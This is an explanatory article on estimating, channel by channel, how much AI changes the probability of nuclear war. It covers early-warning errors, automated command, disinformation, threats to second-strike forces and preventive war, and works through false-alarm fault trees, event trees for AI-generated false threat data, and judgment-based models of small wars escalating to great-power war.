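# Estimating how much AI adds to the probability of nuclear war, channel by channel

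## What a channel-by-channel estimate is

To make a channel-by-channel estimate of how much artificial intelligence (AI) changes the probability of nuclear war, analysts split the effect into separate causal routes, called channels or pathways, judge the size of each and combine the results. Five channels recur in the literature: errors in early warning, automated command of nuclear forces, disinformation during crises, the weakening of a state's retaliatory forces, and preventive war over a lead in AI.

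Analysts split the effect into channels because they cannot observe it as a whole. No country has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945, so they cannot compare how often nuclear wars happen with and without AI. There is more evidence about the parts. Early-warning systems have raised false alarms, nuclear-armed states have gone through crises, and researchers can test how people treat advice from a machine. Splitting also helps readers who disagree about the total find the step they disagree on. But if channels share a cause, the estimate may count the same danger twice, as *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) points out.

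### Retaliation, warning and command

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. Guests on an 80,000 Hours interview, run by the careers-advice organisation of that name, explained that this threat rests mainly on second-strike capability, which is a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one of its own. This is why states put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, which are hard for an enemy to find. Leaders can wait when a warning is ambiguous if they trust those forces to survive, but they have a reason to fire early if they doubt it.

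Some states also keep the option of launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before any warhead lands. Russia and the United States hold forces ready to launch within minutes, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). France has no such posture, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, though US officials believe that China may be moving towards launch on warning. The US government tends to prefer the term "launch under attack" for a launch based on data from several independent sensors. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that term misleading because the missiles would still leave before the attacking warheads went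 off. The policy saves missiles that an attack might destroy on the ground, but it leaves very little time to discover that a warning is false.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the apparatus that detects attacks, informs leaders and carries their orders to the crews who launch the weapons. Its boundaries are loose. Su and colleagues note that the Chinese term refers mainly to software and applications for command, while the American one also includes the infrastructure for planning and decision-making. The retired general Shanahan (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many ordinary military networks feed into them.

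How far AI has already entered this apparatus depends partly on the date and the definition used. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems was all but certain. A year later the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described integration into nuclear systems as under way. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a machine that decides on its own to launch, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

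### The five channels

In the early-warning channel, AI that reads satellite and radar data could report an attack that is not happening, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves, could lead people to pass the error up the chain of command. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how the same kind of software could discard false missile tracks and recognise a faulty sensor. It could also detect a real launch sooner, giving leaders more time. In the automated-command channel, a state that hands steps of the launch process to machines gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake or refuse an order. Yet *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that quicker execution lets leaders think for longer before they give an order, and that automated communications make the order more likely to arrive intact. In the disinformation channel,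 fabricated video, forged messages or a flood of doubtful reports could mislead leaders during a confrontation. The Irregular Warfare Center adds that a falsehood only has to create enough doubt to make caution look weak. AI tools for verifying information and managing crises could reduce this risk. In the second-strike channel, AI that finds submarines and mobile launchers could make a state fear for its retaliatory forces and tempt it to use them first. But AI also supports deception, as *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) argues, so it may also help states hide these forces. In the preventive-war channel, leaders who expect a rival to gain a large advantage from AI might attack while they still can. RAND, the US research organisation, lists this among six ways AI could lead to war. Better monitoring tools could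 lower this risk if they let each side check that the other was keeping to agreed limits.

Other writers divide the risk into different channels. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) separates preventive war from three other dangers: autonomous weapons such as small drones, intelligence systems that locate nuclear forces, and AI in military decision-making. The five-way division has no separate channel for autonomous weapons. A drone attack on missile launchers would fall under second-strike forces, but a drone incident that set off a border war might not fit any channel. Two estimates can therefore differ simply because they cover different channels.

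Not all specialists think the channels add much risk. The RAND researchers judge it unlikely that any of their six routes would directly set off a major war, because nuclear deterrence still discourages aggression and leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary from AI Frontiers, argues that the fixation on machines launching weapons has distracted from more realistic threats.

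### Period, outcome and comparison world

A figure for "the probability of nuclear war because of AI" is meaningless until its author specifies three things. The easiest to specify is the period it covers. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, refuses to use the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" without a time span, and works with the probability per year. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) considers scenarios over roughly ten years, and the forecasts that Open Nuclear Network (2024) published concern a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The period matters more for AI than for most causes because the technology changes so quickly that a channel with little effect in the next two years could account for most of the added risk over the following twenty.

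An estimate needs a threshold for what counts as nuclear war, such as one detonation or ten million deaths. A single weapon can kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people, as the National Academies note with reference to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so a war that stopped after one explosion would probably meet only the lower threshold. The probabilities of reaching the two thresholds may be far apart, and AI may not affect them equally. For example, an AI tool that helped leaders halt a war after the first exchange would lower the chance of ten million deaths without changing the chance of a first detonation. Many authors are imprecise about the threshold. Hellman uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably for ease of exposition, while granting that a nuclear war could stay limited.

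The baseline for each channel is the probability of nuclear war in a world where AI has not changed that channel. AI-attributable risk is the probability with AI minus that baseline, over the same period and for the same outcome. It is negative if AI makes nuclear war less likely. The subtraction is necessary because some of the risk would exist without AI. For example, Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts that in September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The risk from such false alarms belongs to the baseline, and AI-attributable risk includes only the effect of AI on how often they happen or how they end.

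Comparing the years before and after AI arrived can't replace a channel-by-channel estimate, because it would attribute the whole increase in nuclear risk to AI. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025, and China is enlarging its arsenal. Perry World House lists all of these among the reasons nuclear risk has grown. An analyst can include the same events in both the world with AI and the world without it, but that can hide part of AI's effect. SIPRI thinks China's build-up is probably motivated in part by worry about advanced American conventional weapons, which analysts expect to become more autonomous. If the analyst treats the build-up as part of the baseline, the estimate excludes something AI may have helped to cause. No way of setting the baseline is neutral,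 but the analyst can state which one they chose.

### From a yearly hazard to a longer period

The annual hazard, written h, is the chance that nuclear war starts in a given year if it has not started before. To convert it to a probability over T years, start with the chance of escaping. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h. If the hazard stays constant, the chance of getting through T years in a row is that number multiplied by itself T times, and the probability of at least one nuclear war is whatever remains:

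P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Hellman estimates the hazard at around 1 percent a year and applies it to the life of a child born today, which he takes as 85 years. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long is 0.99 to the power of 85, or about 0.43, so the probability of nuclear war within that lifetime is about 57 percent. Multiplying 1 percent by 85 gives 85 percent, which is far too high, but over ten years the same shortcut is nearly accurate (10 percent against 9.6). The formula can also convert a probability over several years into an annual hazard. A hypothetical forecast of a 5 percent chance over 20 years implies a constant hazard of about 0.26 percent a year.

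Nobody believes that the hazard is really constant. Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence, though it made up only 0.13 percent of the time. He assumes a constant rate for the future because no one knows when the next such month will come. This assumption makes little difference to the arithmetic. Five years at 1 percent followed by five at 2 percent give a total of 14.0 percent, and so do ten years at 1.5 percent. The variation matters more when estimating AI's effect, because some channels may operate almost entirely in crises. Forged messages, for example, could raise the average hazard without changing it in quiet years, so an analyst who studied only quiet years would miss their effect.

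### Adding to a hazard or multiplying it

An analyst can express AI's effect on a hazard as an added shift, such as 0.2 percentage points a year, or as a multiplier, the factor by which AI raises or lowers a hazard that already exists. A multiplier of 1 means no change, 1.2 means a fifth more, and 0.8 means a fifth less.

At one particular baseline the two are the same. They come apart as soon as the baseline moves, as these illustrative figures show.

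| Baseline hazard per year | Form of the AI effect | Hazard with AI | AI-attributable risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | add 0.2 points | 1.2% | 1.8 points |
| 1% | multiply by 1.2 | 1.2% | 1.8 points |
| 0.1% | add 0.2 points | 0.3% | 2.0 points |
| 0.1% | multiply by 1.2 | 0.12% | 0.2 points |

If AI's effect is a shift, the risk it adds hardly depends on the baseline risk of nuclear war, but if its effect is a multiplier, the added risk is roughly proportional to the baseline. Two people who agree on the multiplier but differ tenfold on the baseline will therefore differ roughly tenfold on how much risk AI adds.

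Whether a channel's estimate is a multiplier or a shift should depend on how AI affects the risk. A multiplier suits false alarms, because they also happen without AI. It also suits a general rise in the danger of crises. One of Kempkey and colleagues' models uses a multiplier this way, applying a factor for the effect of smaller wars to a baseline rate of great-power crises. Preventive war over an AI lead needs a shift, an amount added to the baseline, because without AI there would be no lead to fight over. The baseline is zero, so multiplying it would still give zero.

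Anyone giving a multiplier also needs to specify what it multiplies. Suppose that false alarms account for a tenth of a baseline hazard of 1 percent, again an invented figure. If AI doubles the hazard from false alarms, the total rises from 1 percent to 1.1 percent. A headline that AI "doubles the risk" of nuclear war would greatly overstate that increase.

### Four competing approaches

Analysts assess AI's contribution to the probability of nuclear war in four ways. Some analyze nuclear war as engineers analyze a reactor accident, by mapping the sequences of failures that could lead to it and assigning a probability to each step. They use the fault trees and event trees that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines for AI accidents generally. Others use structured judgment, in which people assess each pathway under set rules and on a common scale. A more cautious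 group ranks the pathways by how plausible or serious they look and declines to produce a total. Forecasters start with the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by some date and only afterwards, if at all, estimate how much of it comes from AI.

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no published model that puts numbers on all five channels and combines them. One may still exist, especially in classified work. The gap fits a wider habit among writers on catastrophic AI risk, who usually convey uncertainty through narrative and a range of scenarios instead of explicit probabilities, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). The searches did find nuclear-war models that leave out AI, models that include AI but give only the direction of a change and not its size, forecasts of the total, and proposals for the full calculation.

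## Calculating the risk from false alarms and failed safeguards

When engineers first calculated the danger of nuclear power stations, the plants were too new to have a useful accident record. But the engineers knew something about the parts, much of it from the reactors in US Navy submarines (Paté-Cornell 2025, *Quantitative Risk Analysis*). In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, analysts used fault trees and event trees to work from failures of parts to the probability of a major accident. Some people who study nuclear war want to estimate its probability in the same way.

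*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) models the steps towards war, building on work that Martin Hellman published in 2008. It rejects an estimate based on the historical rate of one nuclear war in 72 years, because that war ended when only one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate. Hellman used history to estimate that events that might set off a superpower crisis happen 0.06 times a year, and that each has a one-in-three chance of growing into something like the Cuban missile crisis. He had no historical data for the steps from crisis to first nuclear use and from first use to full-scale war, so he tried values from 10 to 50 percent for each. Multiplying the four numbers gives a probability of full-scale war by this one route of between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year.

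*Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum, 2018) argues that governments also face choices they can't make well without numbers. Keeping missiles on high alert makes a surprise attack less attractive, but it also makes a mistaken launch easier. Whether it is worth doing depends on which effect is larger, and calling both "serious" doesn't show which one is. The same goes for AI in early warning if it removes some errors and introduces others. According to Johns Hopkins APL, an American research laboratory, Hellman's call for serious studies of how often deterrence might fail eventually led Congress to order the review by the National Academies.

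### From alarm to launch

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models one route to war between the United States and Russia, in which leaders on one side wrongly conclude that they are under nuclear attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack. The model leaves out deliberate first strikes and any launch that leaders did not order.

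An alarm has to pass through several stages before it can cause such a war. In the American system, a first report from one type of sensor leads to a "missile display conference", where operators investigate it. If a second type of sensor supports the report, officers call a "threat assessment conference". If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, they call a "missile attack conference" and brief the president, who decides whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia has roughly the same stages.

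The fault tree has inadvertent nuclear war at the top and its possible causes below. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient. In calm times, war requires a threat-level alarm, its promotion to an attack conference and a decision to launch. A crisis adds another route. Officers would then accept evidence from a single sensor, and might even treat a sensor outage as a sign of attack, so an alarm that operators fail to clear in time could reach the leaders without confirmation. The tree also includes a terrorist nuclear explosion that a government mistakes for an attack by the other side, though this added little to the risk.

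To put numbers on the tree, Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms as a Poisson process, which means that alarms arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. With x alarms a year, the probability of at least one in t years is

P = 1 − e^(−xt)

This is the continuous counterpart of the formula 1 − (1 − h)^T. It makes the tree easy to calculate because the analyst adds rates at an OR gate and multiplies the rate by the probability of each further condition at an AND gate. The yearly rate of inadvertent war is therefore the alarm rate times the probability of passing each stage, summed over all the branches.

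The alarm rates come from American counts for 1977 to 1983. There were 999 missile display conferences in those seven years, with between 43 and 255 a year. There were six threat assessment conferences, two in each of three years and none in the other four, so about one alarm in 170 reached that stage.

There is almost no history for the later stages. Barrett and colleagues know of no American alarm that reached a missile attack conference. They count one Russian equivalent, from January 1995, when radar operators picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the case used to authorise a nuclear launch. To estimate probabilities from so little data, they first treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then update on n, the number of times the failure could have happened and did not.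 The resulting average is 1/(n + 2). For a launch in calm times n is 1, the Norwegian case, so the average probability that leaders launch on a false alarm is one in three. For a launch in a crisis they found no applicable case, so n is 0 and the average is one in two. Few people would guess that a president is so likely to launch by mistake. These figures mostly reflect ignorance, but they directly affect the result.

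The risk also depends on whether operators can clear a false alarm before leaders must decide. If operators take y minutes on average to clear an alarm and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still open when time runs out is e^(−w/y). For Russian leaders who fear a land-based missile attack during a crisis, the central values are 3.5 minutes to clear an alarm and 16 minutes to decide, which gives a chance of about 1 percent. A missile from a submarine near the coast leaves them practically no time, so the chance is close to 100 percent.

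Barrett and colleagues put the chance of a US-Russian crisis at 0 to 6 percent a year, with 2 percent the most likely value, and assume that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. They ran the model 10,000 times assuming that leaders might launch on a false alarm at any time, and another 10,000 times assuming that they would do so only in a crisis. Each run drew every uncertain input at random from its range.

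| Annual probability of inadvertent war | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 percent interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The interval's upper bound is 350 times its lower bound in one case and 5,000 times in the other. Four inputs widen the interval the most: the time available for a decision, the number of threat-level alarms a year, whether the apparent attack comes from land or from submarines, and the chance that leaders launch. Which matters most depends on the level of tension and on whether leaders would ever launch in calm times.

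The historical record is a weak check on these figures. The model covers the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, and because no inadvertent war occurred in that time, we can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only probabilities above about 8 percent a year. Barrett and colleagues expect that some inputs are too high, including the frequency of crises, which they take largely from the Cold War. They also think the total could be too low because the model omits many ways the system might fail. They advise readers to give the ranges and trends more weight than any single value. The American air defence command has not released alarm counts since the mid-1980s, so the best public data on how often warning systems err are for systems more than forty years old.

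The model is probably most useful for comparing policies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. If both took their forces off alert half the time, it would fall to 0.5 percent. Bad inputs distort these comparisons less than the individual estimates, because an error that affects both sides partly cancels.

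### Fourteen scenarios and no total

Baum and colleagues tried to list every way a nuclear war could start, and arrived at 14 scenarios in two groups. In six scenarios, a state strikes first, knowing that it is not under nuclear attack. It may be fighting another state directly, supporting one side in a proxy war or facing a crisis without a war, and in each situation the escalation may be intended or not. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has already begun. Four of these start with a real explosion that was not an act of war: an unauthorised detonation, a terrorist group's home-made weapon, or an accident with a state's own weapon at home or abroad. The remaining four start with a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as a rocket launch, human error or a technical fault.

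The rate of nuclear war is the sum of the two groups:

λ_NW = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F

Here λ_T is the yearly rate of threats that could provoke a deliberate first strike, and P_T is the chance that one of them does. λ_F is the rate of false beliefs that an attack has begun, and P_F is the chance that such a belief leads to a launch.

The four terms are correlated. When tension between states rises, threats become more frequent and more likely to end in a strike. Some kinds of false alarm, such as those from military exercises, also become more common, and leaders are more likely to believe any false alarm. A weaker norm against using nuclear weapons would raise the risk in nearly every scenario. The scenarios can also overlap, as they did in the Cuban missile crisis. While the two governments were weighing deliberate attacks, radar operators mistook a satellite for a missile heading to Florida,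 and an alarm set off by a bear nearly launched nuclear bombers from Wisconsin.

Baum and colleagues also collected 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, and sorted them by scenario. They did not estimate any probabilities, because they thought the result would involve considerable guesswork and would probably be quite wrong. But they insist that the probability can be quantified and that the attempt is "not doomed to hopeless guesswork". An analyst using the incidents has to judge how close each one came to nuclear war, and historians disagree about that. By some accounts, one officer on a Soviet submarine prevented the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962, but the submarine's communications officer later said that the crew never came close to firing it. Baum and colleagues found no incidents for two scenarios, unintended escalation in a proxy war and an accidental explosion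 on foreign soil.

In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) considered three pathways to nuclear war: a crisis, a mishap and a conventional war that turns nuclear. For the Cold War, he put the probability of nuclear war at 14.3 percent from crises and 34.9 percent from mishaps, or 44.3 percent for the two together. The mishap estimate depends heavily on the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, which the duty officer Stanislav Petrov reported as false although he had no hard evidence. Lundgren counts this as a real failure of the Soviet system that Petrov happened to stop. Without it, the mishap estimate falls to 14.6 percent. Baum objects that many of Lundgren's other inputs are personal estimates that others would struggle to assess, and the large effect of the Petrov case suggests that he is right to worry.

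### Where AI would enter

None of these models includes AI, but several inputs in the false-alarm model have an obvious place for it.

| Input | Value in Barrett and colleagues' model | How AI could lower the risk | How AI could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarms | 43 to 255 a year | Filter out false tracks | Report objects that are not there |
| Time to clear an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes on average | Check the data faster | Give operators results they can't explain |
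| Time to decide | Almost none to about 25 minutes | Detect a launch sooner | Encourage leaders to act faster |
| Confirmation by a second sensor | Two cases a year or none | Spot a faulty sensor | Make the same mistake with both sensors' data |
| Decision to launch | 1 in 3 on average in calm times, 1 in 2 in a crisis | Give leaders better information | Lead them to trust a false report |
| Crises | 0 to 6 percent a year | Help governments manage disputes | Spread false information |

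The early-warning channel covers most of these rows, but other channels also affect the calculation. Disinformation could make crises more frequent, and in the version where leaders launch only in a crisis, the result rises roughly in proportion to the number of crises. The second-strike channel affects how readily leaders launch, and automated command would shorten or remove their decision. Preventive war over an AI lead belongs with deliberate first strikes, in λ_T and P_T, rather than in a false-alarm model.

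Changing one input at a time may not be enough, because AI could also make failures depend on each other. A 1985 master's thesis reviewed by Baum estimated that separate radar and satellite alarms would coincide within the flight time of a Soviet land-based missile about once in 20,000 years. That figure assumes that the two systems fail independently. But in November 1979 a technician loaded a training tape into an operational computer, and officers held a threat assessment conference even though neither satellites nor radars showed an attack. Having independent sensors didn't prevent this false alarm, because the error entered after the sensors. It likewise wouldn't prevent errors by a single AI system that interprets data from both.

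AI would also make the historical record less useful. If 30 threat-level alarms had passed without one being promoted to an attack conference, Barrett and colleagues' rule would give an average promotion probability of about 3 percent. But those alarms tested older equipment and the people who were used to it. If a new AI system changes the job enough that the old cases no longer count, the count returns to zero and the average rises to 50 percent. The new system might well be safer, but an analyst would have much less evidence of its safety.

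### An event tree for false threat data

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want governments to apply the reactor engineers' methods to AI in nuclear command. Shortly before they wrote, the American and Chinese leaders had agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saltini and Pan think such promises give a false sense of security, because a person in the loop can still act on bad data. They propose that states agree on a level of safety and that each state decide how to reach it. They compare this to a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, which lets the maker choose the mechanism.

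As an example of such a level, they suggest keeping the risk of an accidental nuclear launch, including one based on false data, under 1 in 10,000,000 a year. The US regulator had set a precedent in reactor safety by 1986, with a limit of one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

Their event tree begins when an AI system hallucinates, confidently producing false data about a threat. Redundant systems may correct the data automatically. If they don't, human operators may catch the error by checking the warning system's original readings. If both safeguards fail, the false data become the basis for recommendations to strike. The example below adds the leaders' decision as a last step, and all its numbers are illustrative.

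| Step | Illustrative value | Running total per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces false threat data | 2 times a year | 2 |
| Redundant systems fail to correct it | 1 in 100 | 0.02 |
| Operators fail to catch it | 1 in 50 | 0.0004 |
| Leaders order a launch | 1 in 100 | 0.000004 |

The result is 4 in a million a year, 40 times the suggested ceiling, even though each safeguard works at least 98 percent of the time. Suppose the operators check the data with software that shares the redundant systems' blind spots, so that they miss half of the errors that reach them. The result rises 25-fold to 1 in 10,000 a year, with no change to the AI system that made the original mistake. Paté-Cornell stresses this point about backups in general. The probability that two safeguards both fail is the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails *given that the first has*, which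 may be much higher than the second safeguard's failure rate considered alone.

A tree that starts with AI's mistakes can only show AI adding risk. To find the AI-attributable risk, an analyst must also count the errors that AI prevents. Suppose, again for illustration, that ordinary false alarms contribute 10 in a million a year and that the AI system filters out half of them, lowering the risk by 5 in a million. With independent safeguards, AI then lowers the total risk by 1 in a million, but with the shared blind spot it raises the total by 95 in a million. Saltini and Pan's method can count both effects because it would add up the risk from every initiating event for a given arrangement of AI and non-AI systems. The analyst would calculate this total with and without AI.

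The article's two safety goals, avoiding any increase in nuclear risk from AI and staying below the numerical ceiling, can conflict. An AI system that cut the risk of a mistaken launch from 1 percent to 0.1 percent a year would meet the first goal but leave the risk at 10,000 times the ceiling. Barrett and colleagues' median of 0.9 percent is 90,000 times the ceiling, and even the bottom of their lowest interval is 100 times the ceiling. If their estimates are roughly right, the nuclear powers were far above the ceiling before they added any AI.

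Nobody could confirm such a low figure by watching the whole system, because it would take about 30 million years of operation without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. The individual branches are much easier to test. About 300 trials without a miss would show, with the same confidence, that operators overlook fewer than one error in 100, if the trials resemble real conditions.

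The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a way to run tests of this kind. It calls on several US defence and nuclear agencies to write a standard framework together. Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then put it into practice. They would measure how often an AI model makes things up when it works with realistic and possibly classified data, observe how operators use it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure, and attack the system to see how both the software and the people respond. Such tests could supply numbers for several branches of the tree, though the memo does not set a maximum probability of launch or explain how to combine the results.

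Most official commitments have been of a different type. In its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That protects one step near the end of the process, but the president could still be acting on false data. The FAS memo points out that keeping a human in the loop does not address other problems such as automation bias.

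### Can analysts put numbers on human failure?

A common objection is that nuclear launches depend on people and institutions, which do not fail at steady rates like pumps and valves. Saltini and Pan accept part of this. They write that probabilistic risk assessment struggles with human, organisational and cultural causes of accidents, so reactor regulators require layers of redundant safety systems whatever the calculated risk. They would require the same redundancy in nuclear command. They also admit that states may find nobody can confidently quantify the risk, but they think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough.

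The National Academies are somewhat more hopeful about the method. They note that since the 1970s analysts have extended it to cover errors by operators and managers. Paté-Cornell describes one such extension, the SAM (system, actions, management) model. The analyst first identifies how the equipment can fail, then which actions by operators make each failure more or less likely, and then which management decisions shape those actions. In her example, an oil tanker loses propulsion and drifts towards rocks. The chance of losing propulsion depends on maintenance, which depends on the time and money that managers allow. Whether the ship runs aground depends partly on the skill of the captain and crew, whom managers chose. The analyst also has to account for how people prevent accidents.

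None of her three detailed examples concerns nuclear war, but her approach would apply fairly easily to a warning centre. For example, an AI system might misread a signal, and an officer might accept its report partly because commanders have cut staff or rewarded speed. An analyst who leaves out the commanders might treat the officer's mistake as random, when the same policy could produce the same mistake on every shift.

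Where there are no statistics, Paté-Cornell recommends Bayesian probability, which expresses a degree of belief based on all the available evidence, including expert opinion. She calls expert opinion "both essential and controversial" and thinks it works best when experts stick to the parts of a problem they know from experience. This approach suits the officer at the screen, whom researchers can observe in exercises. It is much less convincing for the president, because no one has experience of leaders who launched on a false alarm, and Barrett and colleagues' figure for calm times rests on a single case. A carefully drawn tree does not make up for this lack of evidence. Baum mentions a 1985 model of US command systems, co-written by Paté-Cornell, with input values described there as "deliberately arbitrary". He comments that its main finding may therefore have no real-world meaning.

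The National Academies conclude that relative risks may be more useful to decision makers than absolute ones, and easier to explain. For AI, using relative risks can also remove some of the worst unknowns. If AI halves the number of false alarms and changes nothing else, it multiplies the risk from false alarms by 0.5, whether leaders would launch on one false alarm in three or one in three thousand. But this works only for steps that AI doesn't change. If leaders also become twice as likely to act on a false alarm because an AI system has endorsed it, the multiplier goes back to 1. The analyst still needs a baseline too, since relative risks generally have to start from an absolute one, as the National Academies acknowledge.

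A narrow question is therefore easier to calculate than the total. The National Academies' example is whether the communications in a nuclear command system work as intended. The National Academies added in a 2024 follow-up report that a reliable analysis needs a realistic and in principle complete description of every path to the outcome. An engineer may come close to that for a warning system. It is much harder for preventive war over an AI lead, because there are no alarm counts to start from and each side can change its behaviour in response to the other. Analysts who want a number for that channel have to ask people for their judgment.

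## Setting the size of each pathway by structured judgment

Where there are no alarm counts or accident records, an analyst can still divide a pathway into steps and use reasoned judgment to estimate the probability of each. These probabilities are multiplied as in an event tree, but most of them come from people who have studied the history and considered what AI might change. Anyone who claims that AI makes war more likely then has to say at which step, and a critic can dispute that step without rejecting the rest. Kempkey and colleagues have made the most careful attempt of this kind that searches found.

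They study only part of AI's effect, namely whether civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states make a war between great powers more likely as AI improves. Most research on AI and war deals with direct confrontation between great powers, and they think it has neglected the smaller conflicts. They also considered whether such conflicts could lead to a loss of control over AI systems, but wrote no formula for that because the mechanisms were too speculative to support even rough values.

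### Two models of how small wars lead to large ones

Model A follows individual conflicts through four steps:

rate of great-power war = conflict rate × involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)

The conflict rate counts smaller conflicts that could plausibly attract great powers, for example because an ally is fighting or valuable resources are at stake. Involvement is the probability that great powers then back opposing sides with weapons, advisers or troops. Escalation is the probability that this brings them into direct confrontation, perhaps because their forces meet by accident or an ally drags them in. De-escalation is the probability that diplomacy or restraint stops the confrontation before war breaks out. Kempkey and colleagues treat the last two separately because a crisis can combine strong pressure to escalate with strong restraint, as the Cuban missile crisis did. The product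 of the factors is a number of great-power wars per year, because the conflict rate is a frequency, although they call it a probability given that a smaller conflict has occurred.

In Model B, no particular conflict has to spread. Smaller wars make relations between great powers worse in general, and a crisis then starts somewhere else:

rate of great-power war = instability multiplier × crisis rate × escalation per crisis

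Kempkey and colleagues judge only the multiplier and leave the other two factors to existing research on crises. The database they suggest lists 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. It covers states of every size, so an analyst would first have to pick out the crises between great powers.

The two models can point to different dangers. A world with many small wars, none of them likely to spread, could have a low risk in Model A and a high one in Model B. A single dispute in the South China Sea could create a high risk in Model A and a low one in Model B. Governments could reduce the danger from many small wars through arms control and alliance policy, while the danger from a single dispute calls for handling that dispute carefully.

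Kempkey and colleagues trace three pathways through these models. The first, proxy escalation, belongs to Model A. Clashes between Chinese and Philippine vessels could draw in the United States through its defence treaty with the Philippines. In Sudan's civil war, at least six outside states give material support to the sides. AI could make such situations more dangerous if an autonomous weapon hit a great power's forces by mistake, or if events moved too fast for diplomats.

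In the second pathway, smaller wars damage the wider strategic environment. For example, military governments in the Sahel expelled French forces and turned to Russian paramilitaries. Nobody knows how reliably a new patron will keep its promises, so rivals may test them. Cheap autonomous weapons could make such changes more frequent by letting a new patron replace the old one at much lower cost.

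In the third pathway, smaller wars serve as testing grounds for military AI. A Ukrainian system called Avengers scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Kempkey and colleagues are close to certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of AI weapons, but they consider it an open question whether this makes great-power war more likely. Cheap drones have inflicted extremely heavy losses on massed armoured attacks in Ukraine, and technology that favours defenders could make war less tempting. Much of the world's spending on autonomous weapons might also have happened without any particular war.

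### Verdicts on direction

Kempkey and colleagues express their confidence with a British intelligence yardstick that ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. Their verdicts for the future, as AI improves, are below. A dash means they gave no verdict.

| Parameter | Proxy escalation | Strategic environment | Testing ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict rate | – | Somewhat likely to rise | Somewhat likely to rise |
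| Great-power involvement | Likely to rise | – | – |
| Escalation | Likely to rise | – | – |
| De-escalation | Somewhat likely to get worse | – | Somewhat likely to get worse |
| Instability multiplier | – | Likely to rise | Somewhat likely to rise |

For the near term, most of the verdicts are one step weaker.

Kempkey and colleagues warn that their verdicts cover only the direction in which a parameter will change, not the size of the change, so a parameter judged "likely to rise" could rise by 1 percent or tenfold. They also admit that the yardstick, which is meant for events that either happen or don't, fits gradual changes poorly. They think the effect of proxy escalation in particular may be small.

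Without sizes, the verdicts don't even show whether the total rises or falls. If involvement rose by 10 percent while escalation fell by 20 percent, the product would fall by 12 percent. Kempkey and colleagues give a reason to expect opposing changes like these. States often use proxies to pursue limited aims and deny taking part, which helps both sides avoid a direct clash. Russia fought this way in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and Kempkey and colleagues argue that tension with NATO escalated when Russia abandoned the approach and invaded openly in 2022. If AI makes secret support cheaper, great powers might get involved more often but clash less often in each case. An analyst who judged the two factors separately could easily miss this connection.

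Every verdict also assumes that smaller states and armed groups will get access to capable AI. Kempkey and colleagues do not forecast when or whether this will happen, so anyone who wants an overall estimate has to add that judgment. For example, if AI would double the risk by spreading, and there is a 40 percent chance that it spreads within the period, the average multiplier is 1.4.

### Running Model A with numbers

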